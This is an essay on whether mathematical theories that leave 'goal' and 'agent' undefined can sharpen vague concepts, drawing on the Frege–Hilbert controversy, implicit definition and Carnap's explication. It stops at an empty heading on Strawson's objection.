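# Whether mathematics built on undefined terms can add to the vague ideas it starts from, with formal models of goals and agency as the test case

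## The complaint against undefined terms, and the words needed to judge it

A primitive, or undefined term, is one that a theory uses without defining it by other terms, such as "point" and "line" in geometry or "set" in set theory. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have built mathematical theories of goal-seeking behaviour that leave "goal", "agent" or "preference" undefined. The theorist introduces a symbol, states some assumptions about it and proves theorems from them. Critics of this work say that nobody knows exactly what a goal or an agent is, and that proofs about undefined goals only restate the uncertainty in symbols. Defenders answer that mathematics has often made a rough idea more exact, and that a good definition may come at the end of the work.

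A very small theory is enough to show the problem. A theorist writes "let G be the agent's goal" and makes two assumptions:

- G is a set of possible histories (the ones in which the agent gets what it is after).
- Of the actions open to it, the agent takes one that makes G at least as probable as any other would.

Let K be a larger set that includes every history in G. If G is the set of histories in which a mouse eats some cheese, K might be the set of histories in which the mouse goes through the only door to the cheese. The theorem is that if some open action would give G a probability of at least p, then the action the agent takes gives K a probability of at least p. By the second assumption, the action taken gives G a probability of at least p, and K is at least as probable as G because every history in G is also in K. So an agent with a good chance of reaching its goal has at least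 as good a chance of passing through whatever lies on every route there.

The proof is correct, but the theorist has not explained what makes a set of histories the agent's goal. The mouse may be after the cheese, relief from hunger, or the source of a smell, and the proof is equally valid in each case.

Published theories are much richer than this, but some have a similar gap. *General agents contain world models* (2025) treats an agent as a policy, which is a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. An optimal agent is a policy that maximises the probability of achieving every goal in a given set. A "bounded" agent need only come within a fixed failure rate of that optimum, and only for goals up to a fixed depth (roughly, how many stages a goal has). The paper defines the goals in the set as mathematical objects, but because the goal is an input, its definition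 of an agent includes no account of what would make one of those objects the system's own goal. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, writes an agent as a list of four items, (G, Π, M, E), and goes further by deliberately leaving open what it is for a goal to be satisfied. Foster offers the list as a way of dividing up the concept, not as a formal model (a mathematical description of something in the world).

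### Axioms, interpretations and models

The two assumptions about G are axioms, statements that a theory assumes without proof. An interpretation assigns definite things and relations to the theory's primitives. For example, "agent" could stand for one particular mouse, the open actions could be turning left and turning right at a fork, and G could be the histories in which this mouse eats the cheese. If the mouse turns whichever way gives it the better chance of getting the cheese, both axioms are true under this interpretation, and logicians call such an interpretation a model of the axioms. If the mouse turns the other way, this is still an interpretation but not a model.

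The axioms are not restricted to mice. The agent could be a stone rolling down a hill, with going on rolling as its only open action, and G could be the histories in which it ends up in the river. Both axioms are then true, because the only action open to the stone is also the best one open to it. They are also true if G is the set of histories in which the stone stops short of the river. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use a "cheese-craving stone" in much the same way against a published measure of goal-directedness, though they acknowledge that the researchers who proposed the measure may already have excluded stones by a separate proposition.

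Formalisation means stating an idea in a language with exact rules, usually that of mathematics or logic. The theorist who wrote down G and the two axioms formalised an idea about goals, and the rules determine what anyone may infer about G. People still disagree about whether the rules also help settle what a goal is.

### Vague, ambiguous and general words

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. In a borderline case, there is no settled answer to whether the term applies. Vagueness is easy to confuse with ambiguity and generality, and the word "child" has all three properties. The encyclopedia points out that "child" is ambiguous, because it can mean offspring of any age or only immature offspring. A woman of fifty is her mother's child only in the first sense. In the second sense the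 word is vague, because no particular day separates the immature from the mature. It is also general, because it covers both girls and boys, and nobody is in doubt about either.

Only vagueness supports the critic's complaint. A writer can fix ambiguity by saying which sense is meant, and mathematicians usually want generality, because a theorem about all triangles is more useful than a theorem about one.

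The definition of vagueness needs refining, because a word can have open cases without seeming vague. *Vagueness as Indeterminacy* discusses "child\*", a word invented by the philosopher Mark Sainsbury. By stipulation, it applies to everyone under sixteen and to nobody of eighteen or over, which leaves sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds as open cases. The common intuition is that "child\*" is not vague, since the range of open cases has sharp boundaries. A primitive can be like this. The axioms about G leave open which set of histories G is, but one can work out exactly which sets they allow. A critic who has shown only that a theorist left a term undefined has therefore not yet shown that the theorist used it vaguely.

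### Why every theory has primitives

Suppose a theory has fifty terms, each defined using the others. If we start with any term and keep moving to a term in its definition, we must return to an earlier term within fifty moves, because there are only fifty. The definitions are circular, and a reader who understood none of the terms at the start still understands none of them at the end. An unlimited supply of terms would avoid the circle, but then the path would go on forever without reaching a word the reader already knows. So some terms must have no definition in the theory.

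"Agent" and "goal" are easy to define in a circle. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents by the complexity of their goals, and at the bottom of the scale it excludes any entity that pursues no goal. Foster likewise distinguishes an agent from an ordinary computer process by its pursuit of a goal. A reader who then explains a goal as whatever an agent pursues has defined each term by the other. One way out is to define a goal as a state of affairs that the agent prefers to the alternatives, but this leaves "prefers" undefined, and defining that word within the theory would only leave some other term undefined.

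So having primitives cannot itself be a fault, since the critic's preferred theory would have them too. The critic has to object to particular primitives and explain what is wrong with them that isn't also wrong with "point".

### Three ways for a term to be undefined

Theories leave some terms undefined because nobody needs a definition. The mathematics of waiting lines doesn't define "arrival", but a shopkeeper with a hand counter can still apply the results because people already agree closely enough on what an arrival is.

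A term may also be undefined but constrained by axioms. For example, "ranks above" could be left undefined but given two axioms: nothing ranks above itself, and if a ranks above b and b ranks above c, then a ranks above c. Military rank satisfies both axioms, as do "is taller than" and "is later than". The relation "beats" in rock, paper, scissors fails the second, because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock does not beat paper. So the axioms admit some relations and exclude others without defining "ranks above". Philosophers call this implicit definition, because the axioms fix what an undefined term may stand for. Hilbert's 1899 axioms for geometry are the usual example. *What are Implicit Definitions?* (Giovannini and Schiemer, 2019) surveys several notions of implicit definition, including a reading on which axioms specify the meaning of a theory's undefined terms.

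The bad case is a term with neither kind of support, one that has no settled use outside the theory and that the axioms hardly restrict. McDermott made a well-known complaint about such terms in computer science in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). One target, as the essay *Truly Part of You* retells it, was a way of storing knowledge in which a program records that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node labelled HAPPINESS to a node labelled STATE-OF-MIND, with nothing else in either node. McDermott's test was to replace the suggestive label with a meaningless one, such as G1073, and ask whether the programmer still admires the system. In a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott also objected to programmers who name parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", and advised them to call a program's main loop "G0034" and see whether they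 could convince anyone that it did what the old name suggested.

The theorem in the small theory of the mouse survives this test. If we rename the goal G0034 and the agent A17, the same proof still works. But the renamed theorem is only a modest fact about sets and probabilities, and it is equally true of the stone. "Goal" has some use outside the theory and some axioms inside it, so the three cases differ by degree, and much of the disagreement over formal theories of goals is about which case a given theory belongs to.

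### The argument in numbered premises

The complaint can now take the form of an argument.

1. A primitive gets its content only from how people understood the word before the theory existed.
2. In the case of "goal" and "agent", that understanding is vague.
3. Deduction neither adds to this content nor sharpens it.

Therefore a theory that takes "goal" and "agent" as primitives restates their vagueness in symbols.

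One reason to accept the premise that all the content comes from earlier use is that axioms connect a theory's words with one another and not with the world. "The agent makes G as probable as it can" relates several undefined expressions, and a reader who had no idea of goals would have no reason to think of the mouse rather than the stone. The ranking example does not refute the premise by itself, because a critic can reply that whoever wrote the two axioms chose them to fit what people already meant by ranking, so the exclusion of rock, paper, scissors was part of the old meaning. To refute the premise, someone would have to show that axioms can settle something about a term that its earlier use had not settled.

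Rajcic and Søgaard directly support the claim that "goal" is vague. They ask what counts as wanting cheese: how badly the mouse must want it, whether wanting cheese tomorrow counts, and whether legal title to the cheese would satisfy the goal. They also ask how anyone could tell a goal from a more finely specified version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by some margin. How strong a want must be is a matter of degree, which produces real borderline cases. But whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece is a choice between two descriptions that may each be perfectly clear, which looks closer to the generality of "child" than to its vagueness.

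"Agent" also has borderline cases. Foster considers programs that keep a cluster of computers in a desired state, trading systems, and autonomous spacecraft, all of which run for long periods and act without prompting. Foster distinguishes them from the new AI agents because they carry out policies that people wrote in advance, while the new agents generate their own, but concedes that learning systems complicate the distinction. Refuting the premise would require showing that people already agree on what counts as a goal or an agent in the cases the theorems are about, or that their disagreements come from ambiguity or generality.

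The premise that deduction adds nothing rests on a fact of logic. A theorem that follows from some axioms is true in every model of them, so adding it to the axioms excludes no models. The stone satisfied the two axioms about G before anyone proved the theorem about K, and it still satisfies them afterwards. For the premise to fail, someone would have to show that proving theorems can make a concept, or people's use of it, more exact even though the set of models stays the same.

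Critics can accept that the theorem about K is true and its proof valid. They object only that the vagueness returns as soon as anybody reads G as "goal" and applies the theorem to a mouse or a machine.

### The rule that critics draw from it

Critics take from the argument the rule that one should settle the definitions before developing the mathematics. Settling a definition here would mean replacing a rough idea with an exact one, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. Given the regress, the rule cannot require a definition for every term. A workable version requires that, before anyone starts proving theorems, chains of definitions end in words that people already apply in the same way. This goes beyond the numbered argument, which concerns what theorems about vague primitives amount to and leaves open whether anyone could settle what a goal is without mathematics.

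Some researchers openly work in the other order. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes the field of that name, which seeks a mathematical account of what agents are and how they reason and choose. Altair writes that the field studies a real-world phenomenon with almost exclusively mathematical methods, but that "we're still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones". An anonymous commenter replied that such work gives claims about the real world an "entirely unjustified appearance of rigor". This is close to the complaint about undefined terms, though the commenter was asking for experiments rather than definitions. Altair answered that the aim was a theory with testable predictions, and that after a little over three years there was no theory to test yet.

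## How axioms can give meaning to undefined terms

Geometry is a good test of the premise that an undefined term gets its content only from how people already understood the word. In *Foundations of Geometry* (1899), the German mathematician David Hilbert set out to prove Euclid's theorems without relying on what anyone already meant by "point" or "line". The logician Gottlob Frege objected that axioms could not define words in the way Hilbert claimed. Today's critics and defenders of undefined terms disagree about many of the same questions.

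### Points and lines without definitions

Euclid described a point as something that has no part. Hilbert began by asking the reader to consider three sets of objects, which he called points, lines and planes. He supposed that these objects stand in relations with names such as "lie" and "between", but he did not describe the objects any further. He wrote on his opening page, which Giovannini and Schiemer quote, that the complete description of the relations follows from the axioms.

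Patricia Blanchette, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy*, illustrates the idea with two axioms:

- There are at least two points.
- Every point lies on at least two lines.

An interpretation specifies which things are the points, which things are the lines, and which relation "lies on" refers to. Suppose the points are two teachers, Ann and Ben, the lines are their school's finance and garden committees, and "lies on" means "sits on". If Ann and Ben both sit on both committees, the two axioms are true and the interpretation is a model. If Ben resigns from the garden committee, there are still two points, but Ben lies on only one line. The second axiom is then false, so this interpretation is not a model.

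Nobody would have called Ann a point before, but she can be one under the axioms because they restrict only how the points, the lines and the relation fit together. For the same reason, nobody can check the points, the lines or the relation separately. When Ben resigns, Ann doesn't change, but the interpretation that made her a point no longer satisfies the axioms.

### What reinterpretation can prove

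Hilbert used interpretations to prove that his axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. In his first proof, a point is a pair of numbers (x, y), and a line is a ratio of three numbers, a : b : c. The point lies on the line when ax + by + c = 0. Under this interpretation the axioms become theorems about real numbers. If someone could derive a contradiction from the axioms, the same steps would work with "pair of numbers" in place of "point", because the derivation would not depend on what "point" means. The theory of real numbers would then contain a contradiction too. Geometry is therefore consistent if the theory of real numbers is.

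The same method shows that a statement is independent of some axioms, meaning that nobody can prove it from them. One looks for an interpretation that makes the axioms true and the statement false. The most famous case is Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, and a miniature version needs only a few people. Call two lines parallel if no point lies on both, and take three axioms, simplified from a set that Giovannini and Schiemer give:

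1. Any two points lie together on exactly one line.
2. Given a line and a point that is not on it, exactly one line through that point is parallel to the given line.
3. There are three points that do not all lie on one line.

Let the points be four people, Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan, and let the lines be the six pairs of people. Cat's pairs with Ann and with Ben each share a point with the line Ann–Ben, but her pair with Dan does not, so there is exactly one parallel to Ann–Ben through Cat. The same holds for every other line and point not on it, and all three axioms are true. Without Dan, there are only three lines, and Cat has no parallel to Ann–Ben. If Eve joins the original four, Cat has two parallels, her pairs with Dan and with Eve. The first and third axioms are true in all three groups, but the parallel axiom is true only in the group of four. So nobody can prove or disprove the parallel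 axiom from the other two.

The same reasoning applies to Euclid's geometry, although it has many more axioms and the models that show the independence of the parallel postulate are larger. Before the nineteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, geometers tried to prove the postulate by analysing the notion of a straight line. Leibniz tried to reduce that notion to simpler ones, and in 1767 D'Alembert called the definition and properties of the straight line the scandal of geometry. These attempts failed because, as the independence proofs show, the other axioms fit more than one notion of a straight line. Adding the parallel postulate determines which notion is meant.

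An independent axiom, unlike a theorem, excludes some models of the other axioms. Hilbert wrote to Frege that every axiom "contributes something to the definition", and that a point is therefore something different in Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry.

The critic could answer that Euclid's parallel axiom only records what people had always meant by "straight line", and that may be true. It is much harder to believe of the rival axiom that a line has many parallels through a given point. This axiom also belongs to a consistent theory, in which the axioms give straight lines properties that earlier users of the term would have rejected.

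### Frege's objections

Frege wrote to Hilbert about Hilbert's book in December 1899. Hilbert would not agree to publish the letters, so Frege restated his case in a 1903 essay, translated into English as *On the Foundations of Geometry* (Frege 1960). He uses "axiom" and "definition" in their traditional senses. An axiom is a thought that we know to be true without proof, and in geometry we know it by intuition, our immediate grasp of space. A definition gives a meaning to a word that had none. Frege argues that one sentence cannot be both. If "two points determine a line" states a fact, every word in it must already have a meaning. If the sentence is helping to give "point" its meaning, it states no fact yet, and once the definition is complete it is true only because of how we decided to use the words. Yet Hilbert had written both that his axioms express basic facts of our intuition and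 that one group of them defines "between". Rohr (2023), in *The Frege–Hilbert controversy in context*, traces the whole disagreement to the two men's different notions of intuition and of its relation to axioms.

Frege also argued that a definition should let us decide cases. Gauss defined two whole numbers as congruent modulo 3 if 3 divides their difference, so we can check that 2 and 8 are congruent by subtracting and dividing. Frege then defined congruence in Hilbert's manner, as a relation that satisfies these axioms: every number is congruent to itself; if a is congruent to b and b to c, then a is congruent to c; and if a is congruent to b and c to d, then a + c is congruent to b + d. He asked whether this would tell us that 2 is congruent to 8, and answered "Hardly!"

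Hilbert's own method proves Frege right that these three axioms don't settle whether 2 is congruent to 8. The axioms are all true if "congruent" means "equal", and then 2 is not congruent to 8. They are also true if "congruent" names a relation that holds between any two numbers, in which case 2 is congruent to 8. But Frege ended his list with "and so forth", and a longer list can settle the question. Suppose we add the axiom that 0 is congruent to 3. Adding this congruence to itself shows that 0 is congruent to 6, and since 2 is congruent to itself, adding again shows that 2 is congruent to 8.

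That example is favourable, as Frege pointed out, because we already know what numbers and addition are. In Hilbert's geometry, "point", "line", "plane", "lie" and "between" are all unknown at once. Frege compared the axioms to a system of equations with several unknowns, and doubted that it had a unique solution. He asked how he could find out whether his watch is a point. Hilbert's first axiom states that two distinct points always determine a straight line. To apply it to the watch, Frege would already need to know that some second object is a point, what counts as a line, and what counts as determining one. He found the other axioms no more helpful. The committee example supports his objection, since whether Ann can serve as a point depends on Ben and on what the lines are.

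In another of Frege's examples, about existence, we "imagine objects which we call gods" and lay down two axioms, that every god is omnipotent and that there is at least one god. If axioms could both define a word and guarantee that something fits the definition, anyone could prove that God exists just by laying down these two. Frege thought the mistake was to mix two levels. The first axiom gives a property that each god must have, while the second is a claim about the concept of a god, that something falls under it.

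The last objection is to Hilbert's consistency proofs. Frege held that axioms are true and so cannot contradict one another, which makes a proof of consistency unnecessary. He also denied that Hilbert had given one, because Hilbert had shown only that certain claims about pairs of numbers are consistent, and Frege saw no reason to infer the same of different claims about points in space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Blanchette's own example to suggest what he had in mind. Take the sentences "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones did not have a dream". Let "Jones" stand for the number 7, "had a nightmare" for being prime, and "had a dream" for being greater than 12. Both sentences are then true, since 7 is prime and is not greater than 12, so by Hilbert's test they are consistent. But a nightmare is a kind of dream, so with their ordinary meanings the sentences contradict each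 other. If consistency depends on what the words mean, changing their meanings can hide a contradiction.

Frege never stated this reason outright, and other scholars, including Michael Dummett, think he was mistaken about what Hilbert's proofs establish. The example is still a fair challenge to anyone who works with undefined terms. A follower of Hilbert can answer it by adding the axiom that whoever has a nightmare has a dream. The number 7 then no longer provides a model, and a contradiction follows in one step. Hilbert did the same for "between" with the axiom that if B lies between A and C, it also lies between C and A. But only someone who knows what nightmares are would think of the axiom about dreams, so earlier understanding of a word guides the choice of axioms, even though the proofs do not use it afterwards.

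### Hilbert's reply

In his reply to Frege, Hilbert accepted that his axioms do not single out one set of things as the points. Every theory, he wrote, is "only a scaffolding or schema of concepts together with their necessary relations". If someone took love, law and a chimney sweep as points, and the axioms held of them, then Pythagoras' theorem would hold of them too. Hilbert considered it an advantage that any theory can apply to infinitely many systems of things. In a later letter, which Giovannini and Schiemer quote, he added that logic can fix a concept only by its relations to other concepts, and he called the statements of these relations axioms. He held that only the axioms taken together define a point, so neither one axiom nor one object, such as a watch, could show what a point is.

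Hilbert replied to Frege that if the axioms do not contradict one another, they are true and the things they define exist. Frege answered with three sentences: A is an intelligent being, A is omnipresent, A is omnipotent. These may be consistent, but that does not show that anything fits all three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still disagree about whether consistency is enough for existence in mathematics, but everyone, presumably including Hilbert, accepts that it is not enough elsewhere. So a consistent theory of goals would not show that anything in the world has a goal.

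Frege tried to continue the discussion, but Hilbert sent only a postcard saying he was busy with work and, later, a short note repeating his position. Friedrich Kambartel, who edited these letters for *Gottlob Freges Briefwechsel* (1980), thinks Frege was right on the logical points, but he quotes the logician Heinrich Scholz, who thought Frege could no longer grasp how radically Hilbert had changed the idea of a science. Mathematicians adopted Hilbert's approach, and logicians now test consistency by a method close to his. Blanchette concludes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, that they have avoided Frege's objections without answering them.

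Frege argued that Hilbert's axioms, if they define anything, define a condition that concepts can meet. The statement "there are at least two points" is about the concept of a point, just as "there is at least one god" is about the concept of a god. Euclid's concept of a point meets the condition together with his concepts of a line and a plane, and so does the concept of a pair of numbers together with suitable concepts of line and plane. On this account, the axioms define a kind of system but don't define the word "point" on its own.

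### When the other words already have a meaning

Giovannini and Schiemer distinguish the two kinds of definition in Frege's examples of congruence and the watch. In an implicit definition in the strict sense, every word but one already has an interpretation, and the axioms leave only one possible interpretation for the remaining word. In a structural definition, such as Hilbert's geometry, the axioms introduce all the primitives together and rely on no earlier interpretation of any of them.

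The order of the real numbers is an example of strict implicit definition. Suppose we know the real numbers and how to add and multiply them, but not what "≤" means. The axioms are that "≤" puts the numbers in a single line, that adding the same number to both sides preserves the order, and that the product of two numbers that are at least 0 is also at least 0. It follows that every square is at least 0, because either z or −z is at least 0, and each multiplied by itself gives z². If a real number w is not a square, then −w is a nonzero square, so −w is greater than 0 and w is less than 0. The axioms therefore allow only one order, in which x ≤ y exactly when y − x is a square.

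This is enough to refute the premise as it stands. Suppose we replace "≤" with "gub", a made-up word with no meaning before the theory existed. The axioms still determine, for any two real numbers, whether the first is gub the second. Critics can fairly reply that this content comes from "plus" and "times", which people already understood. But a primitive that gets its content from other terms still gains content that its own earlier use did not supply.

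In 1900 the Italian mathematician Alessandro Padoa described a way to show that axioms do not define one of their terms by means of the others. The method is to find two models of the axioms that agree on every other term but differ on that one. If the axioms did define the term, the definition would hold in both models. Because it would use only terms on which the models agree, it would give the term the same meaning in both, so they could not differ on it.

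Suppose that we drop multiplication from the last example, along with the axiom about products. One model of the remaining axioms gives "≤" its usual meaning, and another reverses the order, so that 5 ≤ 3 is true and 3 ≤ 5 is false. Adding the same number to both sides preserves either order. The two models have the same numbers and the same addition but differ on "≤", so by Padoa's method, order can't be defined from addition alone. Restoring multiplication and the axiom about products rules out the reversed order. In that order −1 is at least 0, so the axiom requires −1 times −1 to be at least 0 as well, but the product is 1, which is less than 0 in the reversed order.

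Equality and the relation that holds between all numbers are another pair of this kind, since both satisfy Frege's three axioms of congruence. The stone's two opposite goals are also such a pair, since both satisfied the small theory of the mouse.

A search for a pair of models may fail because no pair exists or because the searcher missed it. If no pair exists, the axioms fix the term completely once the other terms have an interpretation. The Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that, in a first-order theory, an explicit definition of the term by means of the others then follows from the axioms. First-order theories make general statements about individual things but not about all sets of those things. So for every primitive of such a theory, either Padoa's method can show that the other terms leave it open, or the theorist could have defined it from them, and may find out how only after writing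 the axioms down.

### When no word has a meaning yet

Strict implicit definition cannot explain how Hilbert's geometry works, because nobody has interpreted any of its words in advance. There are two views of what a structural definition defines. One is that the axioms give each primitive a meaning. The logician Wilfrid Hodges, whom Giovannini and Schiemer quote, calls this "nonsense" and praises Frege for having demolished it. The other, which develops a suggestion of Frege's, is that the axioms define a class of models. Carnap put it this way in the 1920s. He called "point" an improper concept, since nobody can decide in isolation whether an object falls under it, but he thought the axioms also define a proper concept, Euclidean space, since there is a definite answer to whether a whole system of things is a Euclidean space.

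Giovannini and Schiemer think that the first view can survive in modified form. They suggest treating the meaning of "point" as a rule that picks out the points in each model. For the two axioms about points and lines, the rule would pick out Ann and Ben in the committee model and certain pairs of numbers in a numerical one. They also suggest that the meaning could be the inferences the axioms permit. Both proposals give a primitive some meaning of its own, but neither connects the word to one particular system, so someone who has learned the rule still has to be told which model we are talking about.

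Some axioms do not even determine the structure of their models. The three axioms about parallels are true of both the four people and the ordinary plane, which has infinitely many points. Two models have the same structure if their members can be paired off, with none left over, so that the relations in one match the relations in the other. All models of the usual full set of axioms for the real numbers have the same structure in this sense. No axioms can determine more than this, because replacing the members of a model one for one with other things always gives another model.

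### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed how little this may tell us about the world. Bertrand Russell had held that science gives us knowledge only of the structure of the physical world, not of what its parts and their relations are like in themselves. Newman objected that if we know only that the world has some relation with a given structure, we know hardly more than how many things there are.

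Suppose we claim that some relation ranks the things in a drawer from first to fourth. If the drawer holds a spoon, a key, a stamp and a coin, we can list them in any order and let "ranks above" mean "comes earlier on this list". This relation has the right structure, whatever the four things are like. The same argument works for any structure. If we have an example of the structure with as many members as our collection, we can pair each thing in the collection with a different member of the example, and let two things stand in the new relation exactly when their partners stand in the original one. The claim that some relation with this structure exists is therefore true of any collection of the right size.

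The miniature geometry shows the same thing. Any four objects are a model of the three axioms if we take every pair of them to be a line. So if someone tells us that the four things in a drawer "form a plane" in this sense, we learn only that there are four of them.

The claim becomes informative once we can identify the relation independently. We learn only how many things there are from "some relation ranks these four things", but "weight ranks these four things, and the spoon is the heaviest" could easily be false. Counting only natural relations, and ignoring those that somebody made up from a list, could also make the claim informative, but only if someone explains which relations are natural. Adding "natural" to the axioms as another undefined word wouldn't help, because we could choose an interpretation for it too.

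So people have to connect at least some of the words to the world by means other than axioms, though not necessarily by definitions. They can also use elucidation, which means giving hints and examples that help a reader catch on. Klev (2011) argues that Richard Dedekind, who worked on the foundations of arithmetic shortly before Hilbert, expected mathematicians to convey the sense of their undefined terms this way, and that Hilbert did without elucidation. Frege used it for his own undefined terms. He explained the difference between objects and concepts with figures of speech, said he was not offering a definition, and wrote that he had to count on the reader's "willingness to meet us halfway".

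Measurement can also connect undefined terms to the world. If a surveyor uses "line" to mean the path of a light ray, the parallel axiom becomes a claim about light that could turn out to be false. Economists do something similar when they use preference axioms to describe what people choose. The axioms still contribute to the meaning of the terms. In the surveyor's case, they determine what else must be true of light rays if the rays are to count as straight lines.

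The critic's premise is therefore too strong. Axioms can give an undefined term meaning that its earlier use did not supply, either by connecting it to words people already understand or by restricting which structures it can belong to. But axioms alone cannot determine which things in the world have that structure. A critic of a theory of goals can still insist that something else must connect "goal" to mice and machines, and that if only the word's ordinary use does so, the theory will apply to them no more precisely than the ordinary word does.

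## Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

Even if people understand "goal" and "agent" only vaguely, as critics say, a theory of goals can still be exact. The theorist can replace the vague concept with an exact one and prove theorems about the replacement. Carnap called this method explication and described it most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called the vague concept the explicandum and its exact replacement the explicatum. It is hard to tell whether an explicatum is a more exact version of the old concept or a new concept with the same name.

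### Carnap's method

One well-known explication is the definition of "planet". *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) recounts that astronomers had discovered many rocky and icy objects with sizes and orbits like Pluto's. One of them, Eris, was more massive than Pluto, but "planet" had no accepted definition, so nobody could say whether Eris was the tenth. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted three conditions, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*. A planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Eight of the nine recognised planets met the conditions, but Pluto and Eris did not.

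An explication begins by informally clarifying the explicandum. The theorist gives examples of the intended use and of uses to set aside. When the logician Alfred Tarski explicated truth, for instance, he meant "true" as applied to sentences, not as in "true friend". This step sometimes uncovers an ambiguity. Carnap found two concepts behind the word "probability": how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and how often something happens in the long run.

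The theorist then introduces the explicatum, usually with a definition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, axioms can also introduce it, so an explicatum can be an undefined term. Someone who leaves "goal" undefined but states axioms for it may therefore be explicating the word, provided the axioms make it more exact.

Carnap gave four criteria for a good explicatum. Pinder illustrates them with Carnap's own example, in which temperature replaces the everyday concept "warmer":

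- Similarity: people can use the explicatum in most of the cases in which they used the explicandum. If one thing feels warmer than another, it usually has a higher temperature.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern its use. A thermometer gives the same reading whoever is holding it.
- Fruitfulness: it appears in many general laws or theorems. One law relates the temperature of a gas to its pressure and volume.
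- Simplicity: its rules, and the laws in which it appears, are as simple as the other criteria allow.

Each of these criteria is a matter of degree. Carnap let fruitfulness outweigh similarity, as in his example of the word "fish", which once covered whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales because they could state more general laws about the animals that remained.

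Carnap looked favourably on a proposal by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess for comparing the exactness of two expressions. Roughly, one expression is more precise than another if it has some but not all of the other's admissible interpretations, and no new ones. It must keep at least one interpretation, because otherwise a contradiction would count as the most precise statement of all. Naess was writing about how people can understand an expression, but the comparison also suits axioms. Each independent axiom makes the undefined terms more precise because it rules out some models.

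The definition of a planet is not perfectly exact, since astronomers could still disagree about how round "nearly round" is or how clear an orbit must be. But it settles the case of Eris, which was the one they needed to settle. De Benedetto (2023), in *Carnap's Geometrical Methodology*, takes Carnap's considered view to be that whether a concept is exact enough depends on the task.

A critic can answer that an exact definition only moves the vagueness to the question of whether the definition is a good one. Once astronomers have fixed the meaning of "planet", their statements about planets are nearly exact, but it is still unclear whether the new concept is a good replacement for the old one. Carnap accepted this. He thought that because the original concept (the explicandum) is inexact, nobody can prove that its replacement (the explicatum) matches it, and that a replacement is better or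 worse for some purpose but never simply correct. So the vagueness affects what we can conclude from the theorems about the original subject, but it need not affect the theorems themselves.

### When one word hides two concepts

Carnap's work on confirmation shows what we can learn by replacing a vague concept with an exact one. Scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, and two principles about confirmation seem obvious. The first is that evidence confirms any hypothesis that implies it, because a prediction of the hypothesis has come true. The second is that evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms whatever follows from that hypothesis.

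Now suppose it rained today. The hypothesis "it rained today and the Moon is made of cheese" implies that it rained, so the rain confirms this hypothesis. The hypothesis also implies that the Moon is made of cheese, so the rain confirms that too. The same reasoning works for almost any other statement. The philosopher Carl Hempel published a result of this kind in 1945.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains that Carnap separated two exact senses of "confirms". Evidence absolutely confirms a hypothesis if the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence is above some threshold. It incrementally confirms the hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable than before. Evidence can absolutely confirm a hypothesis without incrementally confirming it. For example, the probability that a roll of a fair die is not a six is 5/6. If we learn that the roll is at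 least three, the probability falls to 3/4, because three of the four remaining numbers are not six. With a threshold of 0.7, this evidence absolutely confirms that the roll is not a six, even though it makes that less likely.

The principle about correct predictions holds for incremental confirmation. Rain makes the hypothesis about rain and the Moon slightly more probable by ruling out one way it could be false. The principle about consequences holds for absolute confirmation, because whatever follows from a hypothesis is at least as probable as the hypothesis. Neither kind of confirmation satisfies both principles, so the argument about the Moon fails for either kind.

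Scientists had long used the word "confirms" without noticing this, and Carnap confused the two relations in parts of his 1950 book. He distinguished them clearly in a preface to the second edition, in 1962. Some apparent vagueness in a word may be ambiguity of this sort, which people may find only when they try to write exact rules.

### Tarski's test for a definition of truth

Carnap's criterion of similarity is loose, and he did not give a general way to check it. Tarski had been stricter when he defined truth for formal languages in 1933. He stated in advance a condition of material adequacy, which a definition had to meet in order to count as a definition of truth. The definition must imply, for every sentence of the language, a statement of this form:

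"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

If a language had only two sentences, "Snow is white" and "Grass is red", we could define truth for it by saying that the first is true exactly when snow is white and the second exactly when grass is red. An interesting language has infinitely many sentences, so we can't list a condition for each one. Tarski instead defined the truth of a long sentence in terms of its parts.

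Any two definitions of truth that meet Tarski's condition agree on every sentence of the language, even though the condition isn't itself a definition. Both make "Snow is white" true exactly when snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence.

Even so, Tarski's exact concept of truth differs from the ordinary one. English speakers can say "This sentence is not true", which is true if and only if it is not true. Tarski avoided this contradiction by defining truth for one language in a second, richer language, so the first language contains no such sentence.

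Other tests of adequacy leave more freedom. Mathematicians use ordered pairs, in which (3, 5) differs from (5, 3). The philosopher W. V. Quine thought an adequate definition of them had to meet only one condition: if (x, y) and (z, w) are the same pair, then x is z and y is w. One standard definition identifies (x, y) with the set {{x}, {x, y}}, which meets the condition. But {{y}, {x, y}} also meets it, and the two definitions identify (3, 5) with different sets. Quine saw no harm in this, because either definition does everything mathematicians want from pairs.

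A theorist of goals could use the same procedure and start by stating what any acceptable definition must imply, for example that a rolling stone has no goal. But a definition can pass such a test and still be of little use. Dutilh Novaes points out in *Two conceptions of criteria of adequacy for formalization* that Tarski asked for formal correctness and faithfulness to the informal notion, whereas Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness was new.

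### Strawson's objection

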